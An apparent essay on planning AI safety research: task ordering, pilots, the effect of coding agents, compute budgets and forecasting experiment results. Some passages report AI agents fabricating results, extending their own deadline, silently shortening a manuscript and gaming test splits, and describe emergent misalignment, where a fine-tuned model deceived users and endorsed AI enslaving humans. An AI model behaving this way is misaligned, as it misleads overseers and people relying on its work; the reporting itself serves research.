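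His example has an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one that takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. The first method counts the time saved when a failure makes the other task unnecessary. Starting with the easy task gives a 10% chance of saving 240 minutes, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 on average, so the easy task should come first. If the hard task took only 2 hours, starting with the easy one would save just 12 minutes on average, and the hard one should come first.

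The second method assumes that a failure can come to light at any moment, and that the risk is the same in every minute of work. Call this failure rate *λ*. If a task lasts *T* minutes, split that time into *n* short intervals, each with a failure chance of about *λT/n*. The chance of getting through them all is (1 − *λT/n*) to the power *n*, which approaches *e* to the power −*λT* as the intervals get shorter. That must equal the task's chance of success, *p*, so:

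$$p = e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{T}$$

For the easy task, −ln(0.9)/30 is about 0.0035 per minute. For the hard task, −ln(0.4)/240 is about 0.0038. The hard task has the higher rate, so it should now come first.

The two methods give different results because they assume the researcher discovers a failure at different times. Under the first, a hard task that fails always uses up the full 4 hours. Under the second, it fails after about 1 hour 42 minutes on average, so trying it first wastes less time. Steinhardt acknowledges that neither assumption is quite right. A dataset's flaws may appear gradually, while a comparison with baselines may be inconclusive until the last run finishes. The choice hardly matters in this example, since the better order saves 6 minutes on average under the first assumption and less than 2 under the second.

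Steinhardt prefers the second method for longer projects because he thinks the first requires checking every possible order, and ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. But checking every order is unnecessary when all the tasks must succeed and their outcomes are independent, a case covered in Ünlüyurt's review *Sequential testing problem* (2025). The best order then comes from dividing the time each task takes by its chance of failure and working from the lowest result to the highest. That gives 300 for the easy task (30/0.1) and 400 for the hard one (240/0.6), so the easy task comes first, as before. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers discovered this rule independently in the 1960s. If the outcomes depend on one another, though, there is no known fast method that always finds the best order.

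Both methods give the same order for the invented project.

| Technical step | Weeks | Chance of success | Failure rate per week | Weeks ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the large model | 6 | 50% | 0.116 | 12 |
| Probe on the small model | 3 | 80% | 0.074 | 15 |
| Comparison with baselines | 5 | 70% | 0.071 | 17 |
| Dataset | 4 | 90% | 0.026 | 40 |

The transfer should come first and the dataset last, but the researchers can't transfer a probe before building it, or build one without data. In the planned order, the team would do an average of 12.8 weeks of technical work before it failed or finished. The ideal order, if it were possible, would reduce that to 10.6 weeks, a saving of only 17%. Steinhardt expects sorting tasks by failure rate to improve efficiency by a factor of two or three, but he doesn't show where that figure comes from. He expects a larger gain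 from quick tests of each part before anyone tries to complete it.

### Cheap tests of the riskiest step

A small sample is often enough for a first test. If a project involves training a model on a large dataset, Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading some by hand and checking a few statistics before the slow work of preparing the rest. The two invented researchers could spend their first week checking 200 answers by hand, training a rough probe on the small model and trying it on the large one. If they keep 100 of the answers for testing, the measured accuracy could easily be off by 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a promising probe from a useless one, but not to tell which of two good ones is better.

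Researchers can also measure a ceiling, the best result the method could achieve, by temporarily replacing a difficult part with an idealized version, such as one that uses information the finished system won't have. The invented team could train a probe directly on the large model's activity, using the correct labels. If that probe can't separate true answers from false ones, a transferred probe of the same kind almost certainly can't either. A good result is less informative, because training directly on the large model skips the transfer, which the team most needs to test.

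Simple baselines can also come early. Before building anything, the researchers could ask the large model whether each of the 200 answers is true. If it is right 95% of the time, a probe has little room to do better, and the researchers will have learned this in an afternoon instead of around week 18, as planned. When the final method will be hard to program, a slow, brute-force version can show whether the idea works at all.

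Suppose the one-week test of the transfer looks promising 90% of the time if the full transfer would work, and 40% of the time if it wouldn't. Since the transfer has a 50% chance of working, the test will look promising 65% of the time. A good result raises the chance that the transfer will work to 69%, and a bad one lowers it to 14%. The test has a 35% chance of a bad result in one week, which is a failure rate of 0.43 per week, nearly four times the rate for the full transfer step.

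If the team drops the project after a bad test result, the average technical work falls from 12.8 weeks to 9.8, including the test. The chance of the full result also falls, from 25% to 23%, because the test sometimes rejects a probe that would have worked. The team still gets about 18% more full results per week of technical work, as long as it has other projects worth moving on to.

Researchers should find out why a test failed before drawing a broad conclusion from it. Steinhardt warns that a single failed attempt may cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. He once spent months on different approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the first couple of weeks of data. The researchers in the invented example should therefore check whether their rough probe failed because the signal isn't there, 200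 answers were too few, or they read the wrong part of the model.

### How AI agents change the durations

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have greatly reduced the time and effort these early tests take. A researcher quoted by Willison (2026) used to build a rough experiment or ask a student to run one, and now gets a first answer with a coding agent and a few days of GPU time. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers that they can set up a whole machine-learning experiment in minutes. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that agents will cut the time for literature surveys, data processing and rebuilding baselines from weeks to days, but notes that nobody had directly measured their effect on this kind of research.

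Running the experiments still takes time. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed three coding agents doing research from idea to paper. Claude Code took 13.0 hours, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1, and all three spent most of that time on experiments. Kimi Code was the fastest but not the most efficient, since it also fabricated more and didn't use its full compute budget.

Agents also have to wait for access. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five unsupervised runs each produced a draft paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, but usage limits added 6.3 hours of waiting to one run. In three runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers took all their timings from separate records, which is a sensible precaution for any team whose agents help keep its log.

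Checking can take longer than before, because there is more to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that agents can often produce a piece of research before the field has a reliable way to judge it. Checks are strongest for code and experiments, where a program can be run or a result compared with a held-back number. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a research pipeline for studying flies, with stages that take experts days to months to build. The agents completed several stages, but struggled most when they had to judge their own work without a preset criterion. They sometimes looked at images of their intermediate results, as a scientist would, but mostly failed to interpret them correctly.

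*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) shows what careful checking involves. The researchers used agents to design, program and run experiments on a computer game and a simulated conveyor. They registered every experiment in advance, tested each analysis script on cases with known answers, and had a program compare every reported number with the original logs. These checks caught a statistic that wrongly included decisions made when the player had no ammunition, and an agent that had shortened the manuscript without telling anyone. Such checks take time that a plan from a few years ago wouldn't have included.

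Deciding what to do next may not get faster either. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, Fletcher finds that starting a project now takes almost no effort, so he can see which of many ideas are promising, but he can't finish many more of them than before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that people's work could shift towards verifying that agents designed and ran experiments correctly. But it also cites evidence that AI can sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark, so choosing between ideas may get faster.

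How much faster a whole project becomes depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. In a METR (2026) note, Kwa argues that the effect of a researcher producing eight times as much code depends on how important code is compared with thinking, experiments and writing. He says that these conclusions are his own and that others at METR disagree. With the 10 weeks of coding assumed earlier, doing the coding eight times faster would still leave the invented project at about 17 weeks.

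Faster coding can also change which step to test first. Suppose agents cut the dataset from 4 weeks to 2, the small-model probe from 3 to 1 and the baselines from 5 to 2, but the transfer only from 6 to 4, because much of that step is spent waiting for runs on the large model. If the chances of success stay the same, the small-model probe now has the highest failure rate, at 0.22 per week, followed by the baselines at 0.18 and the transfer at 0.17. The researchers should then get the small-model result straight away, since it takes only a week. They should still run the rough transfer test early, because agents will probably have made that quicker too.

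## Forecasting compute needs

Coding agents make an experiment quicker to set up, but it still needs the same number of GPU-hours to run. A project's total GPU-hours may rise, because a team that can set up a run in an hour will probably try more of them. A compute budget has to cover all of these runs, not only the ones that appear in the paper.

The two invented researchers budgeted only for the ten final runs that will test the probe and its baselines on the large model, at 400 GPU-hours each. But they first have to choose settings for the probe, such as which layer of the model it reads and how fast it learns. Researchers call a systematic trial of such settings a sweep. A sweep of four layers and three learning rates takes twelve runs, one for each combination.

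| Part of the invented project | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten final runs | 4,000 | $10,000 |
| Sweep of twelve settings | 4,800 | $12,000 |
| Failures and reruns (a quarter more) | 2,200 | $5,500 |
| Total | 11,000 | $27,500 |

The project needs 2.75 times its compute budget. Without more funding, the original 4,000 GPU-hours will cover only eight runs after allowing for failures, perhaps four to choose the settings and four final runs.

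### What a final-run budget leaves out

Skipping the learning-rate sweep can give a wrong answer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared two ways of training a small model to recognise unsafe prompts: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. With learning rates based on earlier research, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate. After a sweep of six learning rates for each method, LoRA was ahead by 0.4 points, close enough to count as a tie. The first comparison took 30 runs, the sweep 60 and the second comparison 30. A project with only enough compute for one comparison would have completed a quarter of these runs and got a misleading result.

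Baselines need tuning too. The hypothetical sweep covers only the probe, so the probe could outperform the baselines just because the team tuned it more carefully. Giving one baseline the same twelve tries would add 6,000 GPU-hours, including the allowance for failures.

Researchers also repeat runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, to see how much the results vary by chance. If results have a standard deviation of *σ* and each method gets *n* seeds, the smallest difference that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

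$$d = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 percentage points, three seeds per method can detect a difference of about 4.6 points, and fifteen can detect a difference of 2 points. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many runs.

Extra seeds may add little compute for a probe, because most of the compute goes to running the language model to record its activity. A team that saves this activity can retrain the probe without running the model again. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), an interpretability project, used 1,000–1,200 GPU-hours, and recording activity for probes was one of its two main uses of compute. Fitting the probes afterwards took several thousand CPU-hours.

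The saved activity needs storage, however. If the invented project's large model has 80 layers with 8,192 values each, and each value takes two bytes, then the activity for a million tokens (words or parts of words) takes up 1.3 terabytes. Saving only the four layers in the sweep would reduce that to about 66 gigabytes. One analysis in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) needed about 17 trillion stored values, or 34 terabytes at two bytes each.

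Failed runs and evaluation also take up part of the budget. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) reports an audit of a biology project's computing records. Crashed and failed runs accounted for 10% of the project's 17,506 hours of training. That is less than the invented project's allowance of a quarter, but the team later replaced some of the runs that ended cleanly. Making predictions with the trained models took another 5,585 hours, almost a third as much as the training.

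Calls to commercial models are a separate expense. *CausalFlow* (2026), which repairs the failures of AI agents, spent about $85 on its main tests and $45 on ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. These sums are small, but the ablations cost more than half as much as the main tests.

A team may still need compute after it submits its paper. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), experiments added after review used about 4,200 GPU-hours, more than the invented project's original budget. A six-month grant may have ended by then.

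Teams that copy compute figures from published papers will usually budget too little. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a total of 2,996 GPU-hours, assuming every experiment worked the first time, and says the project most likely used far more. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports about 1,000 GPU-hours, excluding preliminary experiments. Many machine-learning papers include a checklist that covers whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, but not how much more.

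### How much compute goes to development

Some of the best measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that trains open language models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for Ai2's OLMo models. These runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, about half the 913 used for final training. Their share of GPU time was larger, at about 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 0.7 hours for every hour of final training, probably because GPUs sat idle more often during experiments. People who rent GPUs pay for idle hours too, so the ratio of hours is the better guide for them.

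*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the later Olmo 3 models took 4.6 hours of development for every hour of final training. It attributes the increase to the number of training stages, each with its own settings to choose. The ratio was 2.2 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and 13 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Final fine-tuning runs are short, so the many trial runs soon use more compute in total than the final one.

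Companies' spending shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The OpenAI total includes about $1 billion based on a guess that the company spread some research costs over two years. Without that amount, the share would still be only 12%.

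A few small projects have published their totals too. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which tested whether language models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their internal activity, used about 600 GPU-hours, only a fifth of them on the reported experiments. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), on brain recordings, used 15,000 GPU-hours, including 9,500 on reported experiments. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) used 300, including 200 on reported experiments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only about 1,000 of its first 48,000 GPU-hours on pilots, calibration and failed runs, because its sweeps were the experiment and so counted as reported work.

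The table applies these ratios to the invented project's 4,000 GPU-hours of final runs.

| Source of the ratio | Other compute for each unit of final or reported compute | Invented project's total (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 13 | 56,000 |
| OpenAI in 2024, by spending | 9.4 | 42,000 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 4.6 | 22,000 |
| *Latent Introspection* | 4 | 20,000 |
| *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, before review | 1 | 8,000 |
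| Earlier OLMo models, by hours | 0.7 | 7,000 |
| *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 0.02 | 4,000 |

The invented budget's ratio of 1.75 is plausible, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The company figures are the worst guide to a small safety project, because they include basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Fine-tuning at Ai2 is a closer comparison, since a safety team also makes many short runs. But Ai2 could afford to try many versions, so its ratio reflects what it spent, which may be more than it needed. At that ratio, the invented team would spend $140,000 of its $150,000 grant on compute.

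The small projects are the best comparison. But most teams don't publish their compute totals, so there are only a few such projects to compare with, and they may not be typical.

### Ideas tried for each success

A team may also have to try several ideas before one works. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that tries to improve on the method in an existing paper. For each paper, the researchers generated about ten ideas to get one that worked. People rejected some in advance, and others failed to beat the original method. Miyai and colleagues cite a much larger project, DeepScientist, which generated about 5,000 ideas and got 21 real innovations, or about one in 240.

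The two rates differ partly because DeepScientist had a stricter definition of success. Neither is a base rate for human researchers, who may choose their ideas better. Some apparent successes also fail a closer check. Miyai and colleagues' system often improved its scores by exploiting how the test data was grouped, an invalid shortcut that a specialist would have spotted immediately. A compute budget should therefore include reruns of promising results after someone has checked the code.

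If each idea has a 10% chance of working, a team will need ten tries on average to get one success, but ten tries give only a 65% chance of at least one. Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 tries. At the invented project's 400 GPU-hours per run, 22 tries would take 8,800 GPU-hours. Using tests a tenth the size of a full run would cut the total to 880. Predicting which ideas are worth running would reduce it further, as the next section explains.

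### Extrapolating from a pilot

A pilot can turn a guess about GPU-hours into a measurement, but one pilot isn't enough to separate the fixed cost of starting a run from the cost of each example. Suppose the invented team runs its small model on 1,000 answers, which takes 4 GPU-hours, and then on 2,000, which takes 6. Each extra 1,000 answers takes 2 hours, so the fixed cost is also 2 hours. If the large model is ten times the size and needs ten times the compute, then ten final runs on 19,000 answers will take:

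$$10 \times 10 \times (2 + 2 \times 19) = 4{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

If the team had simply multiplied the first pilot by 19, it would have forecast 7,600.

Scaling compute by model size gives only a rough estimate. *Latent Introspection* used about 75 GPU-hours for ten seeds on a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Adjusting for model size and number of seeds gives an estimate of about 50 GPU-hours for three seeds on a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, but the two models of that size took 30 and 21. The 75 GPU-hours included a second analysis, which may explain part of the difference.

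The forecast can also be far too low. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it doesn't fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A team that times a run on two GPUs and forgets to count both will halve its estimate. Some GPUs may also be idle for much of a run. In one stage of Olmo 3's training, the GPUs that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time while others generated text for it to learn from.

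Longer outputs also take more compute. The last stages of training took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, and 7,100 for the version that answers directly. A forecast based on a pilot with a model that gives short answers would badly underestimate the compute needed to run the same experiment on a reasoning model.

Even if the pilot predicts compute needs correctly, its result may not hold at a larger scale. In *Latent Introspection*, one document added to the prompt stood out from the others on the 32-billion-parameter model but not on the 72-billion one. Conversely, the signal that the invented probe looks for might exist only in the large model, and then work on the small one would not find it.

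If the best settings carry over from the small model to the large one, the team can run its sweep on the small model at 40 GPU-hours per setting, and the whole project will need 5,600 GPU-hours instead of 11,000. To check this with little compute, the team can run the two best settings and one poor one on the large model. If their order changes, the team should budget for running the full sweep there. Ai2 did most of its development at large scale, and about 70% of the environmental impact of developing its earlier OLMo models came from the two largest sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

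### Prices, queues and lost access

A correct forecast of GPU-hours can still lead to a wrong budget if the price changes. The invented project's $2.50 an hour is low for an H100, a widely used GPU. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that buyers were paying $2.74 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, 11,000 GPU-hours would cost about $30,000 or $39,000. Prices can also jump during a project. The provider Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of GPU by 17–21% on 1 October, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

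Buyers of identical capacity can pay very different rates without knowing it, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. A team should therefore get several quotes. It can also reserve GPUs at a fixed price, but then it pays for them even when a bug stops the work.

A larger cash reserve may not help if no GPUs are free. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* used eight rented GPUs for about three weeks, or roughly 4,030 GPU-hours, which is almost exactly what the invented researchers budgeted. On the same machine, 11,000 GPU-hours would take more than eight weeks of continuous use. If the researchers shared the machine and could use it only half the time, they would need more than 16 weeks, but their plan allows only 11 for the transfer and the baselines. They should therefore forecast the waiting time separately, ideally from the cluster's recent records.

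A team can also lose access to a model. If the invented team uses a commercial model as a baseline and the provider withdraws it halfway through, the team will have to repeat the finished half with a replacement. Miyai and colleagues recorded the exact version of the model their system used, which helps others interpret the results but wouldn't restore access if the provider withdrew the model. *Latent Introspection* avoided most of this risk by using only models with downloadable weights, which a team can keep running from its own copy.

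### Cash, credits, clusters and staged release

The way a funder supplies compute determines who bears these risks.

| Form of support | If GPU prices rise | If the project needs less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The team can afford fewer hours, but can switch provider | The team may be able to spend the rest on salaries |
| Credits with one provider | The team gets fewer hours and can't take its credits elsewhere | The team can't use the rest for salaries |
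| Hours on a shared cluster | The team keeps its hours, but more people may join the queue | Other users get the hours |

Cash suits a team that doesn't yet know what hardware it will need. Credits suit a team that has chosen its model and a provider that offers it. A shared cluster protects best against rising prices, but only if the funder says how many GPU-hours the team will get and by when. OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team was vague on both points.

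A funder can also release any of these in stages. Suppose the invented project's funder pays $15,000 for the sweep once the probe works on the small model, then $12,500 for the final runs if the sweep produces a probe that transfers. Both amounts include the allowance for failures. The researchers' estimates imply a 72% chance that the first payment will be needed and a 36% chance that the second will. The funder would therefore spend $15,300 on average, instead of $27,500 up front.

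The saving depends on quick decisions. The project's other costs, mostly salaries, come to about $5,400 a week. If the researchers have no other work while they wait, and each decision takes more than about two weeks, the delays will cost more than the funder saves on compute. A funder that wants to release compute in stages should therefore agree in advance on what result will trigger the next payment, so that it can decide within days.

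## Predicting whether an experiment will work

If a team could predict which of its experiments would work, it could skip the rest and save much of its compute. Experienced researchers seem to be poor at predicting this from a description of the idea alone. Language models have recently become useful for predicting the results of some experiments, especially when they can read the results of earlier ones.

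### Ratings before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether ratings of an idea predict how the finished project turns out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a project on prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. Expert reviewers had rated the ideas before the projects began, and a similar group rated the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written the idea.

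| Average rating (1–10) | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher on every measure but scored lower by the end, although the final differences were too small to be statistically significant with 43 projects.

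The reviewers' average effectiveness rating for people's ideas hardly changed after the projects were carried out, so their initial ratings were about right for the group as a whole. But the reviewers couldn't tell which ideas would work. The correlation between ratings before and after was 0.02 for people's ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. This is like a forecaster with good calibration and almost no resolution. With so few projects, the true correlations could still be as high as about 0.5.

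The mismatch arose partly because reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers who saw results relied heavily on them, and also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. In six projects based on AI ideas, researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions. Current models may generate better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the drop for AI ideas may be out of date, but the near-zero correlation for people's ideas doesn't depend on the model.

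People may be better at judging whether an experiment can be carried out. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI systems that write research proposals. Experts rated one system's proposals 0.78 points more feasible than the other's on a ten-point scale, and an AI agent then successfully ran 20 of that system's 40 proposals, against 11 of 40 from the other. A run counted as successful if the experiment was carried out as described, whatever it found. The result compares two groups of proposals, so it doesn't show that experts can pick out the feasible ones within a group.

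### Choosing between two ideas

Ratings depend partly on taste. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, instead asked which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, which has a factual answer. They took the pairs from conference papers, so they already knew the results. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking a model.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs on language-model topics, five to each pair. Most had published on the topic they were judging. The majority view was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic gave 60.0%, but that overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers after seeing who was right.

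Wen and colleagues also built a forecasting system by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and giving it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, even when given the same papers. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

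Published comparisons differ from the choices a team faces, because researchers rarely publish a method that performs worse than every alternative. A fairer test used unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, pairing each new idea with its baseline. The system correctly predicted which would do better in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

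### Forecasting the size of an effect

A team also needs to know how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started with working solutions to eight past machine-learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and detecting toxic comments. Three language models each proposed 12 changes per competition, 288 in total, and then implemented their own. One change, averaging two classifiers' predictions instead of using one, cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

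Five models then predicted each idea's new score, given the task, the existing code and its score, and the proposed change. Bansal and colleagues left out 19 ideas because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task. The table gives R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The last column is R² divided by the figure in the column before it.

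| Model | R² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.6 |

The best model, Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation and got the direction right for 82% of ideas. All five models underestimated large effects. For example, when a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

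Scaling the predictions up to correct for this would be a mistake, because a researcher knows only the prediction before the run, and in the last column the actual changes were, on average, smaller than predicted. Both patterns occur because some of the largest actual effects could not have been foreseen and some of the largest predictions were errors. Researchers should shrink a model's forecast towards the average, as Kahneman and Tversky's editor did with the sales estimate.

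Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. A model that forecast a team's last project well may therefore not forecast the next one as well. Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest increased Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49, but more reasoning made little difference for the two weakest models.

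These results probably overstate how well the models would do on a real team's ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be designed to make the score worse, so that outcomes would go in both directions. The forecasting models weren't told which ideas were meant to do this, but may have recognised some. According to the study's counts, someone who knew whether each idea was meant to improve or worsen the score, and assumed it would do so, would have been right about 74% of the time, not far below Opus 5.5's 82%.

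A real team tries to propose only ideas that help, so its experiments' outcomes will usually be closer together and harder to tell apart. If the predictable variance halved and the unpredictable variance stayed the same, an R² of 0.49 would fall to 0.32.

Bansal and colleagues also ran each idea only once, so some of the measured changes were noise that no forecaster could predict. Each run took at most 15 minutes, and none of the tasks concerned AI safety.

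### What a forecast adds to the choice of experiment

Even an imperfect ranking can save a lot of compute. Bansal and colleagues give a simple formula for how much, which assumes that predictions and outcomes follow bell curves. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them, which is the square root of R². An idea with a prediction of *x* then has an average outcome of *rx*. If the highest of *n* predictions averages *m*, the idea ranked first gains *rm* on average. The best of the *n* actual outcomes averages *m*, so:

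$$\frac{\text{average gain from the idea ranked first}}{\text{average gain from the best idea}} = \frac{rm}{m} = r = \sqrt{R^2}$$

For ten ideas, *m* is about 1.54. Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 gives an *r* of 0.7, so the idea it ranks first is about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average idea, while the best idea is about 1.5 better. The table applies this to ten ideas for the invented probe project, at 400 GPU-hours per run.

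| What the team runs | GPU-hours | Average gain over a typical idea |
|---|---|---|
| One idea at random | 400 | 0 |
| The idea ranked first | 400 | 1.1 |
| The top three, keeping the best | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| All ten, keeping the best | 4,000 | 1.5 |

Running the top three gets most of the benefit with 30% of the compute. If ideas are very easy to generate, the team could instead generate about 45, have the model rank them, and run only the top-ranked one, which would also gain about 1.5.

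With the lower R² of 0.32, the top-ranked idea of ten would gain about 0.9. This gain is relative to the average idea, and the average idea may make things worse. If only one idea in ten works, as with the AI research system in the previous section, the top-ranked idea may still fail. And if a few ideas are far better than a bell curve allows, missing one of them would lose much more value than the formula suggests.

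### Learning from earlier experiments

Unlike the models in that study, a team partway through a project has a record of earlier experiments on its task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 experiments on language models across nine setups. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of new changes, with and without these records, and measured how closely its ranking of the changes correlated with the actual ranking.

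Across five setups, records from the same setup raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. The smallest set, 34 records on training a model to write code, raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. A small team could collect that many in a single project. Records from other setups helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five setups for training small models from scratch.

The records helped more than a better model or more reasoning did. In the one setup where Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, the weakest model with records (0.64) ranked ideas slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning raised Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest reasoning level.

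Superficially similar experiments can mislead forecasters, though. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple statistical method that forecasts from the most similar past experiments. It predicted that a variant of an optimiser called Muon would improve one setup, because similar changes had mostly helped in other setups. But this setup already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 had correctly predicted this without seeing any records of past experiments. Choosing a reference class is difficult for the same reason.

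Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that didn't improve anything. Records of successes alone give a model or a new colleague little help in predicting which experiments will fail.

### Surprises in safety research

The best-known test of whether safety researchers could predict a result concerns emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes that it didn't mention to the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. For example, it deceived people, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that it claimed AI should enslave humans.

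Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results and found that they didn't expect them. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who led the research, calls this "a little survey" and says he isn't aware of any theory that predicted the effect.

After publication, some people said the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans answering one of them by pointing to the survey. Without the survey, nobody could have told whether critics had expected the result or only believed afterwards that they had. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up, treats the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment. But people remember this experiment partly because it was surprising, so it can't show how often safety results surprise researchers.

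The discovery was also accidental. The team had been studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and asked a model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values. The model answered that it was not. A forecast for that earlier project would have covered its original question but missed the finding that became better known.

A surprising result needs more checking than an expected one. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time when an effect is real, and 10% of the time when it isn't, because of a flaw in the data or code. If researchers initially thought the effect had a 50% chance of being real, a positive result should raise their estimate to 90%, but if they started at 5%, it should rise only to 32%.

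Several teams have since reproduced emergent misalignment, so the basic effect is real, but some findings about it have changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths.

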